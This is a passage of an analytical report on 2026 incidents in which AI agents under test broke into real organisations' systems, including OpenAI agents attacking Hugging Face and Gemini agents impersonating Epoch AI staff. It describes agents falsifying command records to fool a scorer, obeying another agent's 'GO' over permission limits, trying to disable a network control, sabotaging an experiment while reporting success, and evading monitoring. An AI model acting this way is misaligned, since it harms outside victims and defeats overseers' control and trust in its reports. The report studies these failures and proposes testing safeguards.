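Of all these cases, the Hugging Face one gives the clearest evidence that agents knew they were doing something unintended. Wijk and colleagues checked samples of 10 to 30 records for this. Agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and the researchers found none that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". They went ahead mainly because they thought the information would be useful. Some were also inclined to help other agents even when it hurt their own chances. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but might teach the others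 something.

A few agents refused, including one that saw others running commands on Hugging Face's servers, called it clearly unethical and stayed out. Others hesitated but then continued. In an example from OpenAI, an agent stopped because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued, although it had no more reason to accept orders from that agent than from anyone else on the board. OpenAI suspects that the agents' habit of communicating came from training them to work in teams. The same training may have made them too ready to obey one another.

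The group was more reluctant to deceive individual people, which is odd because it was breaking into a company at the time. An agent that had come across access to someone's email proposed writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for permission to read it. It raised the idea on the board as an ethical concern, and another agent told it not to send the message. This is nearly the reverse of the October test, in which agents sent messages in the names of real employees but are not reported to have got into the live website.

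Most of the deception was aimed at software. The agents developed a way to make the record of a command differ from the command that had run, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records contained such falsified entries. The ones investigators found were small, obvious trials. In every case where an agent explained a falsified entry, it wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not a human. One agent, however, used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it an innocuous description that would have misled any person who read it.

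These findings come from records that nobody could have read in full in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, its summary of the malicious change did not make clear that the change was deceptive. OpenAI removed some details before publication, but the investigators say they have noted any omission that is important to their conclusions. The finding that agents knew they were out of bounds is fairly secure because the investigators quote agents saying so, but the counts of the agents' motives are rougher.

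### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on the 16th, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI's own security alert came on the 19th, after agents had turned back to its internal network and begun taking over part of that too. OpenAI connected this to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and admitted its involvement on the 21st.

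OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 4 July, agents overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. The security team found and closed one of the routes the agents had used, and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. But the people leading the response did not know what had been seen in May, and tests resumed within days. OpenAI later ran its current reasoning monitors on the records and found that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

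Most of the attackers stopped early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board, including all the main organisers of the attack, went silent at the same moment. This was not because anyone had caught them. The investigators suspect that some unrelated process shut them down, but could not identify it.

The attack did less harm than it might have, but agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took complete control of one. They obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's internal messaging, and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the attack's details and provide $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a technical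 report a month later. The company also restricted access to the research model, delayed its largest training runs and now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in tests of its more capable models.

### How the October test compares

The October agents did less damage than OpenAI's, and there is no sign that they got into the live website, whereas Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. The October test differs from the earlier ones in how little the testers had done to invite an attack. Irregular, AISI and OpenAI had all told their agents to hack something, and AISI and OpenAI had turned off filters that might have stopped them. Trajectory Labs had set a mathematics task and left Google's protections on.

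That contrast needs qualifying, because "protections on" can mean different things. After its incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could cut that rate by more than a factor of 100. A company that reaches a model through an API usually writes its own instructions and surrounding software, as Trajectory Labs presumably did. Its agents may therefore have had Google's filters but lacked the kind of instructions and software that greatly reduced compromises in OpenAI's test.

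The tests also differ in who first noticed what the agents were doing. AISI caught its own agents, Hugging Face and Epoch AI were the first to notice when they were the targets, and nobody noticed in the May test. Epoch AI is the only target known to have noticed during a test of this kind and tried to talk to the agents.

| | Irregular, May | AISI, July | OpenAI, July | Trajectory Labs, October |
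|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Closed, but agents got out | Open until the last round |
| Safeguards | Isolation, which failed; use of filters not reported | Cyber filters off; general security monitoring | Isolation, which failed; cyber filters off; reasoning not monitored | Google's API protections on; none added by the tester |
| Instruction | Break into an invented company's software | Solve a hacking challenge; no rule against deceiving people | Exploit a program through one specified flaw | Find official answers to problems that did not exist, and never stop |
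| Awareness that the target was real | Only after getting in, according to Google | Mixed evidence | Agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope | Some agents told the copy from the real website; their reasoning is unpublished |
| Deception | None reported | Fake identities used on a maintainer; earlier posts edited | Mainly attempts to fool an automatic scorer | Messages in the names of real staff; false claims to be engineers |
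| Coordination | None reported | Later agents reused accounts left by an earlier one | About 1,200 agents on a message board, about 700 in the attack | Message board; number of users unknown |
| Harm | Three companies' systems entered; reportedly no information taken | No real-world harm found | Wide access to Hugging Face's systems; some private data taken | No private data accessed; staff time lost |

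## What the agents' conduct shows about the model

Trajectory Labs never asked for an attack, so the October test could reveal more about Gemini 4 Argon's own tendencies than a hacking exercise would. But three explanations fit most of what the agents did. They may have been obeying the order never to stop, they may have thought the attack was a permitted part of a test, or training may have given them a tendency to use forbidden means to reach goals. More than one explanation can be true, because different agents may have acted for different reasons, and an order to persist may bring out a tendency that would otherwise stay hidden.

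### Obedience to the order

Developers train language models to follow instructions, and the testers repeatedly gave these agents one emphatic instruction. Honest searches could not succeed. On this explanation, the agents escalated because the prompt kept them working after every acceptable method had failed. With a calmer prompt, they would have written a short note saying that the problems did not seem to exist.

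Small changes in a prompt can have effects this large. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to label records in which another model had refused an instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of calls when the prompt said that developers would use "non-compliant" records to discourage such refusals in future models, and in 28% without that sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Gemini model, mislabelled only 1% even with the sentence, so the same wording can affect one model much more than another.

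### Belief that the attack was part of a test

The agents had many clues that they were in a test. Someone had asked them for the answers to problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. During the attack, Epoch AI, which tests AI models, opened a hotline for agents, something websites do not normally offer intruders. Later agents encountered a copied website, a version with a planted flaw and a simulated network control. Players in a hacking exercise are meant to use planted flaws, and an agent that thought it was in such an exercise would not have thought it was harming anyone.

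Gemini models also seem unusually quick to suspect a test. In a simulated AI laboratory that Lynch and colleagues built, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5 of 20. No other developer's model did so in more than two runs. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, an audit by Google DeepMind, found that the models sometimes recognised a scenario as fictional and then played the part of a misaligned AI. Sometimes a model concluded that the scenario was testing its ability to deceive and that it should pass. According to a reader's comment on the audit, removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the prompt reduced sabotage, which would fit a model that behaves worse when it thinks nothing real is at stake.

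This effect was unusual. The audit found that Gemini typically acted more safely when it recognised an evaluation. Suspicion made little difference in the simulated laboratory, where Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion (58%) and 4 of the other 8 (50%). The kind of test an agent suspects also matters. A break-in counts as success in a hacking exercise but as failure in a safety test, so an agent that guessed Trajectory Labs was running a safety test had a reason to behave well.

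### A disposition from training

Reinforcement learning can reward a forbidden shortcut as much as honest work. Over many tasks, a model could learn to treat restrictions as obstacles. This explanation doesn't require a special prompt or a mistaken belief. It is also the most worrying of the three, because the model would carry the habit into ordinary use, where no program grades its work.

The DeepMind audit describes something similar in earlier Gemini models and calls it "excessive goal-seeking". Models with a goal sometimes gave too little weight to unstated limits, and a prompt that encouraged them to act as agents could lead them to sabotage. The tendency appeared to grow with capability, so if the trend continued, Argon would be more prone to it than earlier models.

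Agents also misbehave when nobody is testing them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success each appeared in about 2% of sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test, then quietly disabled it.

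If each of 40 independent agents had a 2% chance of serious misbehaviour, a rate that was not measured on Gemini, there would be a 55% chance of at least one misbehaving. A rare tendency could therefore easily explain one agent misbehaving in October, but several agents misbehaving in several ways would be harder to explain unless they copied each other or the prompt made misbehaviour much more likely.

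### Which explanation fits the record

Trajectory Labs says that nobody told the agents to break in or pose as staff. This is the main difficulty with explaining their conduct by obedience alone, because the order covered how long the agents should work, not how. Some agents also lied on the hotline when they could have followed the order just as well by asking openly. We would expect this if they had the disposition, but an agent that thought the staff were characters in an exercise might have told the same lies. No published account mentions a rule against lying or breaking in, so the agents may have gone against common sense without disobeying anyone.

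The agents that recognised the copy and looked for the real website are the best evidence against the idea that the agents believed they were in a permitted exercise. An agent that only wanted to win an exercise already had a target in the copy. In May, according to the explanation from Google that Bot Mutiny summarises, Gemini stopped once it realised that it had got into a real company's website, whereas some of the October agents went looking for the real website. They may still have seen the redirect as a puzzle, with the real website as the prize. Their return to the website also doesn't show whether they were following the order or acting on a disposition. An agent under orders to find official answers would go to the official website, and so would one with a habit of getting round obstacles.

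Believing that its target is real may not make an agent much less likely to attack. When AISI replayed its July scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often.

The attempt to switch off the simulated network control fits all three explanations, even though it looks like the clearest use of forbidden means. Restoring the connection is an obvious next step for an agent that has been ordered never to stop and can't reach anything. An agent could also take a planted control to be part of an exercise. And a model that tends to remove obstacles would try to remove this one too.

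The order the agents were given and a disposition in the model together fit the record best. The order explains why the agents kept going after honest methods had failed, and the disposition explains why some turned to lies and passwords. The agents' belief that they were in an exercise probably mattered more in the later rounds, when much of what they found really was planted.

### Google's own assessments

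Google's assessment of Argon is more directly relevant to the disposition explanation than work on older Gemini models because it concerns Argon itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach to the model's safety and security on 13 October. The alignment assessment in Google's safety report covers cheating, overreach and specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a task but defeats its purpose.

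Frequent cheating in an assessment of this kind would strengthen the case that the agents' conduct reflects a disposition of the model, but would not prove it. A model that cheats in its own exercise harms nobody outside the exercise, whereas Epoch AI was an outsider that had not agreed to take part. A low rate of cheating would not settle the question either, unless the assessment put the model under pressure similar to an order never to stop. Developers can also penalise cheating during training, which may remove the habit or teach the model to hide it.

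Google's report also covers awareness of being tested. Its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons discusses this awareness together with deliberate underperformance. The concern is that a model that suspects a test will hide a dangerous ability and look safer than it is. The October test raises the opposite possibility, that a model might behave worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt.

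An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, examines whether Gemini models can scheme, meaning knowingly and deceptively pursue an aim their developer does not share. Its tests measure whether a model can work out its own situation and get round oversight. A model that fails them very likely can't scheme successfully. Such a failure is less reassuring about conduct like that in October, because a model can cause trouble for an outsider without hiding what it is doing. The agents recognised a copied website and got past a proxy, but they were hardly stealthy. They sent thousands of requests and wrote to the staff of the organisation they were probing.

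### Harmful compliance and agentic misalignment

On Anthropic's alignment blog, Lynch and colleagues sort agents' failures into two broad kinds: harmful compliance, in which a model follows a harmful request, and agentic misalignment, in which it pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions.

In one simulation of harmful compliance, a founder is closing down his company and wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. He asks an agent on his laptop to tidy up the records. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tampered with them in 13 of 20 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6.

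The simulated AI laboratory was a test for agentic misalignment. The agent had objected to an experiment that would remove certain concepts from a model's internal workings, and its manager had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run, it replaced the data needed for the removal with zeros, let the job finish and reported success. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would provoke such failures, partly by trying them on Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, so these rates don't show how often it would interfere in ordinary use.

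The October conduct fits neither kind well. The request for mathematics answers seemed harmless. A strict reader might call it a request for a leak, but nobody would read it as a request to impersonate an employee. There is also no sign that the agents had a motivation of their own. Unlike Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sabotaged its user's project, the October agents were, if anything, too devoted to their user's project.

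The later rounds come closer to agentic misalignment. By then the testers had added a redirect, a block and a proxy rule to keep the agents off the live website. An agent that understood this and went back anyway was working against the people who ran it, even though it was still trying to complete the task they had given it.

A definition of misalignment that includes the use of unintended means fits the October conduct better, but applying it requires some idea of what the developer intended. Lynch and colleagues note that Google has published no equivalent of Claude's Constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec describing how Gemini should behave. If it had, outsiders could at least check whether the agents had broken Google's own rules.

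Whichever label fits, an agent that failed to see the harm needs different safeguards from one that saw it and went ahead. To judge which happened, Lynch and colleagues consider what the model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning and how it behaved in similar runs. They treat written reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect what drives a model's actions. For the October test, only the alternatives are reasonably clear from the published accounts. After AISI's July incident, by contrast, Anthropic examined the records of all nine runs in which Mythos 5 had gone out of bounds, one of them in particular depth.

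### The missing comparisons

The published accounts describe only one combination of task, order and model. They mention no comparison that would show which part of it produced the attacks. At least five are missing:

- The same task without the order never to stop. This would show how much of the conduct came from the pressure in the prompt.
- A task with an honest solution. Agents that attack only when they are stuck are less worrying than agents that attack to save effort.
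- An explicit ban on intrusion and impersonation. An agent that ignored it could not have mistaken the testers' silence for permission.
- Other models on the same task. These can differ widely, even when they come from one developer. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, cites the latest figures from Palisade Research's unwinnable chess games, in which OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and the older o1-preview attempted to in 36%.
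- Separated agents, with no shared package cache. Vaid's experiments show how strongly one agent's cheating can influence another's.

Reports of other agents' attacks can't fill these gaps. Cable and colleagues used the records of two web services to find failed hacking attempts on government websites. Such records can show that an agent attacked, but not how many other agents had the same opportunity and didn't.

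### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

The testers would need an isolated environment containing the website of an invented organisation. Each agent would work alone with a fresh package cache. The testers would decide beforehand which actions count as an attack, such as trying to obtain a password, using a false identity or trying to disable a control with a clearly stated purpose. They would run the October prompt first as a baseline and then change one thing at a time.

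| Change to the October set-up | If the order caused the attacks | If agents thought attacks were permitted | If training gave them the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the order never to stop | Attacks nearly disappear | Little change | Fewer attacks, but many remain |
| Say that the systems are real and their owner has not agreed | A small fall at most | Attacks nearly disappear | A small fall at most |
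| Ban intrusion and impersonation | Attacks nearly disappear, since agents can obey both instructions | Attacks nearly disappear | Attacks continue, perhaps less often |
| Make the problems real but very laborious | Agents do the work | Agents attack if the website still looks like an exercise | Some agents attack to save effort |

The ban would be the most informative single change, because only a disposition predicts that many attacks would continue under it.

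The experiment would need only about 300 agents, with about 60 for the baseline and 60 for each of the four changes. If 30% of agents attacked under the October prompt and 10% did so without the order, groups of that size would give the testers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Lynch and colleagues used 20 runs per model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models. Even 60 runs could miss rare behaviour, because the true attack rate under the ban could still be about 5% if none of the 60 agents attacked.

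Telling the agents that the systems are real is the weakest part of the design, because it would be untrue and a model that often suspects a test may not believe it. The testers could look for doubts in the agents' reasoning, but an agent may have doubts without writing them down. They could also tell another group the truth, that the systems are simulated and the agents may attack them. If this group attacked much more often than the baseline group, most of the baseline agents had probably not assumed they had permission. If the rates were similar, the baseline agents had either assumed they had permission or not cared whether they did.

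Attacks might well fall sharply without the order but continue under the ban, which would suggest that pressure brings out a disposition that a plain rule doesn't suppress. The testers would then need to repeat the experiment with other developers' models to see whether the disposition is specific to Gemini.

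## Who was responsible, and what testers should do

Trajectory Labs has accepted that its procedures were at fault. According to 凤凰网, the company admitted that it ran the experiment without the consent of the organisation its agents attacked, and that it relied too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards without adding its own.

Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, adds a third failing from the company's report, a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Neely doesn't specify which part of the experiment this affected, but it would help explain why nobody stepped in on the first day. The manager isn't to blame for taking leave, but a company that runs 40 agents on the open internet needs a second person who can stop them.

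### The tester's share and Google's

The reliance on built-in safeguards is hard to excuse because Trajectory Labs was testing whether the model would break through safety restrictions to finish a task. Until it knew the answer, it couldn't count on the model's restraint to protect Epoch AI. In an October analysis of its own July incident, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

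Trajectory Labs also chose the task, the prompt, the internet connection and the level of supervision. It knew that honest work would fail, because it had made up the questions. By the morning after the first attack, it also knew what its agents would do with an open connection. The company is therefore most to blame for the later returns to the live website, even if the agents did less on those visits than on the first day.

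Google trained the model and sold access to it, with protections that did not stop agents from looking for administrators' passwords or posing as real people. A filter on the prompt would have found nothing wrong, but Google says its protections for Argon also include monitoring after launch and enforcement against accounts. Every decision the agents made passed through Google's servers. No published account mentions a warning from Google to Trajectory Labs. Google had also probably known since late July that Gemini had broken into three companies during Irregular's test, but it said nothing in public until September. That was still early enough for Trajectory Labs to take notice.

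In Google's defence, it couldn't see that the questions were invented or that Epoch AI had not agreed, and a stricter filter might also block people who test their own websites.

Holding one company responsible doesn't reduce the other's responsibility. The missing sandbox doesn't excuse the model's conduct, and the set-up would have been imprudent even with a better model. The balance also depends on who is using the model. An ordinary customer who accidentally sets an impossible task has no sandbox, because they bought the agent to work on the real internet, so Google has to provide most of the protection. When a test is designed to provoke misconduct, that duty falls mainly on the tester. Trajectory Labs therefore bears most of the responsibility for what happened to Epoch AI, but Google still has to explain why its model used false identities when nobody had asked it to.

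### Realistic tests and people who never agreed to them

There is a serious case for testing agents in real surroundings. If an agent behaves differently in a sealed test, any harmful tendency that testers miss will appear later among customers, where it could hurt many more people. Finding it early might justify a small risk to one website.

But Epoch AI bore that risk, and nobody had asked for its consent. Ward made the same complaint in August about the summer's incidents, which had reached "real companies that never signed up for it". Medical trials also benefit people who don't take part, but researchers still have to find volunteers.

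Trajectory Labs could easily have asked Epoch AI first. Warning Epoch AI's staff need not have changed the agents' behaviour, because the agents would not have known about the warning. Epoch AI also had its own reasons for wanting to know whether agents would try to steal FrontierMath answers. It might have offered a separate server, much as it later agreed to the use of a copy. It might also have refused, in which case Trajectory Labs would have had to find another target or build one.

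Even with Epoch AI's consent, an open connection would not have been safe, because an agent looking for answers might next try a mathematician's personal website or a code repository. OpenAI's agents started with programs on a test server and ended up inside Hugging Face. A tester can't get permission from everyone an agent might reach, so consent is useful only if something also limits where the agent can go.

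### The Menlo Report

Researchers who study computer networks faced similar problems long before AI agents existed, for example when they scanned strangers' machines or studied networks of hijacked computers. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, a set of nonbinding ethical principles for such research. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 document behind American rules on human experiments, and adds a fourth.

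*Respect for persons* covers consent, and extends to people who are not subjects of a study but whom it affects through their computers. Epoch AI's staff were in that position. According to Neely, agents impersonated them by name and job title. *Beneficence* asks researchers to identify possible harms beforehand and reduce them. In October, testers could have quickly identified Epoch AI's website as a likely target by asking where an agent would look for official FrontierMath answers.

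*Justice* concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. Epoch AI lost staff time and Trajectory Labs got the results, though Epoch AI and everyone else who studies agents can now learn from them too. Trajectory Labs did best on the principle Menlo added, *respect for law and public interest*, which includes openness about methods and results. It contacted Epoch AI by the next morning and later published an account of its own mistakes.

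The principles are harder to apply to agents than to a network scan. A researcher who scans a network decides which requests to send and can work out their effects in advance. Trajectory Labs could not have listed what its agents would try, which is a reason to leave a wider margin for error and makes an open connection harder to justify.

### Computer crime law and intent

Defense One (2026) wrote that human hackers would face criminal prosecution for doing what the agents did in AISI's July incident. It is less clear whom a prosecutor could charge when agents do it, because the main American and British offences depend on what a person intended or knew.

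The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also covers attempts, so the agents' failure would not rule out an offence. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was entitled to use for work. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed into that part of the system, even though his purpose was improper. Under the majority's test, a person either is or is not allowed into a given part of a system. The court left open whether a contract or written policy can set that limit, or only a technical barrier.

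A password-protected administrator's account is a clear example of a closed gate, while public web pages are closer to having no gate. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the federal appeals court for California and other western states concluded that the ban on access "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can open.

The Act therefore fits the October incident badly. On the first day the agents tried to get past access restrictions, but no person is known to have wanted them to. A program can't commit a crime, and Trajectory Labs says it never ordered a break-in. When agents later returned to the live website, the testers could no longer claim to be surprised. But expecting something is not the same as intending it, and those agents may only have read public pages. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the company's records showed that it expected new attacks on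 the live website and wanted to see them.

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows that it is, even if the attempt fails. Someone who starts an agent causes a computer to perform functions, but wanting an answer is different from intending to secure access that one knows is unauthorised. Recklessness is enough for another of the Act's offences, but that offence concerns impairing a computer, and the October agents are not known to have damaged or slowed anything. The Act also requires a link to the UK, and no published account of the October test mentions one, so AISI's July test would be the more natural British case.

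Criminal law already covers people who act through someone else. An adult who sends a small child to steal is guilty of the theft because the adult intended it. A tester who gives a program a goal without intending the methods it uses is more like a dog owner who failed to supervise the dog properly.

Civil law may suit that situation better. Negligence requires no intent, only a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, and after July the harm was easy to foresee. But Epoch AI mainly lost working time, and American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over the cost of investigating an intrusion, usually once losses reach $5,000 within a year, but they still have to prove a violation of the Act. No published account mentions a lawsuit or a criminal investigation.

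### Reporting duties in California and the EU

Neely writes that nobody required Epoch AI or Trajectory Labs to publish anything, and that no regulator had the mandate to ask. This seems right under the two best-known AI laws with reporting duties, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, since neither appears to cover an outside tester like Trajectory Labs.

As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Nothing suggests that Trajectory Labs has done this. The law applies to Google, but the October events don't seem to meet its definition of a critical safety incident. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. The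 rest covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, and excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. The October agents deceived Epoch AI, not Google, during a test of whether they would break restrictions.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the thinking behind California's law. The state trusts frontier companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check. The report concludes that the state still needs to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a gap in the law's coverage of outside testers could be copied in other states.

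Under the EU AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A company that only uses such a model has to report them only if its system counts as high-risk, a category that includes uses such as hiring and policing but not a search for mathematics answers. A serious incident also has to involve something like a death, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, so lost staff time probably wouldn't qualify.

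*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) called for legal oversight of AI testing about two weeks before the first attack on Epoch AI. It argued that the procedures behind the summer's incidents were "dangerously inadequate to prevent foreseeable harm". But it addressed companies that test their own models before release. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran the October test, and Argon was probably already on general sale when it began. A law limited to developers testing their own unreleased models would not cover that test.

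### How affected organisations find out

Epoch AI had already noticed the agents when Trajectory Labs told it about the attacks the next morning. Many targets don't notice such activity. According to Ward, Anthropic's July review of 141,006 past test runs found three break-ins, the earliest of which had gone undetected for about three months. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the activity.

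The company that runs the agents usually has the only full record of what they did, so it is best placed to warn others. OpenAI has sent notices about its agents' activity to more than 100 organisations. Even so, outsiders have found some cases before the company disclosed them. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada's national archive* that the research organisation Transluce traced the attempts to May and June. When the story came out on 1 October, Canada had found no breach and OpenAI was still reviewing the matter.

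Outside researchers also found the agents' posts on the German wiki. According to Clark, the activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI learned of it, which suggests that the company could act quickly once it knew. It took longer to tell the public. According to Moody (2026), agents posed as the wiki's administrator, using an account name in which a Cyrillic letter replaced a Latin one that looks almost the same. A volunteer skimming the list of edits could easily have missed this. Few small websites have the staff to run their own investigation, as the Wikimedia Foundation did without waiting for a notice. Willison quotes the Foundation's statement that its investigation found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents.

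OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out a voluntary process for disclosing such behaviour. It came with six reports on conduct OpenAI had observed in the previous six months. The process should help researchers, but a target needs to hear about an intrusion whether or not the developer considers the model misaligned, because the website's owner has to check the same logs and change the same passwords in both cases. Google gave the absence of misalignment as its reason for not disclosing the May break-ins.

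Neely suggests that Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI acted more responsibly than any statute could have made them, because each was certain the other would publish. Both reports came out on 13 November. He credits "a planted honeypot and a public confession" with doing more for testing standards in a fortnight than any AI bill. His argument has some merit, but this pressure exists only when the target has noticed the attack and knows who was behind it. In Irregular's test of Gemini, nobody noticed for about two months, and no victim could have published anything.

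### The proposed safeguards

Trajectory Labs advises anyone who tests for misalignment to use a completely isolated sandbox, even if the model is already public and the test has nothing to do with cybersecurity. Including tests unrelated to cybersecurity goes beyond the lessons of the summer. The danger was obvious then because Irregular, AISI and OpenAI had all asked agents to hack something, whereas a mathematics question doesn't seem to need containment.

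According to Neely, Epoch AI proposes three minimum standards: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the institute made after its July incident: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. AISI had paused its highest-risk tests, and it resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

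The table compares these proposals with what happened in October, assuming that the tighter internet controls are an allowlist and that whoever monitors the test can stop it.

| Safeguard | First attack on the live website | Returns to the live website | Message board | Attempt on the simulated network control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand (Epoch AI) | Prevents it or turns it into an agreed test | No effect | No effect | No effect |
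| Isolated sandbox (Trajectory Labs) | Prevents it | Prevents them | No effect if agents share a cache | No effect, but nobody outside is at risk |
| Tighter internet controls (AISI) | Prevents it | Prevents them | No effect if agents share a cache | No effect |
| Live monitoring (Epoch AI and AISI) | Cuts it short | Cuts them short, but may miss the page reader | Cuts it short if someone reads the messages | Cuts it short |
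| Redesigned test (AISI) | Prevents it if the target is an invented organisation in a sandbox | Prevents them on the same condition | Prevents it if each agent has its own cache | May make it less likely |
| Full reporting (Epoch AI) | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Isolating the test environment would have done the most to prevent the attacks. This was evidently practical for Trajectory Labs, which had an isolated environment running within two weeks of the first attack. AISI reached a similar conclusion about the July events, writing in a passage quoted by Defense One that internet access controls "would likely have prevented" them.

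Consent would have mattered only at the start. The agents returned to the live website, twice by Neely's count, after the organisations had agreed to leave it alone. The first attack and those two returns would account for Epoch AI's three events.

An alarm set off by any connection to Epoch AI's address would have caught the first attack within seconds, but it would have missed the agent that used a page reader. To catch that agent, someone would have had to follow the agents' own records. At more than three requests a second, a person could not have kept up without software to pick out the suspicious ones.

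None of the proposals, as the available accounts describe them, mentions the package cache. This is surprising, because agents at both OpenAI and Trajectory Labs used one to exchange messages. A read-only cache would fix most of the problem. A tester who wants to study how agents cooperate could leave the cache shared, provided the agents are in a sandbox.

Setting stop conditions, which are rules fixed in advance for ending a test, would also help. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that, after the summer's incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it plans higher-risk tests by outside companies, including their requests for internet access and their stop conditions. If Trajectory Labs had decided beforehand to shut everything down as soon as an agent tried to deceive a real person, the experiment would have ended on its first day. The company kept testing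 after the first attack and did not suspend its tests until 2 November.

### Who would enforce a standard

Trajectory Labs says the industry has no common standard for safe testing. It says it has begun to draw up standards and recommendations for experiments like this one, but 凤凰网 gives no date or details. Irregular is writing a paper on containment for hacking tests, and the Australian government has published *Securing AI testing environments*. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers AISI's help in establishing practices that could later become formal standards. It doesn't seek to impose requirements and mainly addresses frontier developers, and a small testing company could ignore it along with the other guidance.

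Neely is optimistic because private bodies have set safety standards before. Insurers needed to know which ships were likely to sink, so they funded Lloyd's Register, and in 1894 fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. Governments turned much of that work into law decades later. But those insurers had a financial reason to fund standards because they paid for sunken ships and burnt buildings, while a tester usually pays nothing when its agent wastes a week of a stranger's time.

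Model developers could change that more quickly than legislators could. Google already vets the cyber defenders who get Argon without guardrails, and it can close a customer's account. It could require anyone testing its models for misalignment to run the tests in isolation and report any contact with outsiders. It would still have to identify those customers, because the October prompt looked like an impatient request for help with mathematics, not a test.
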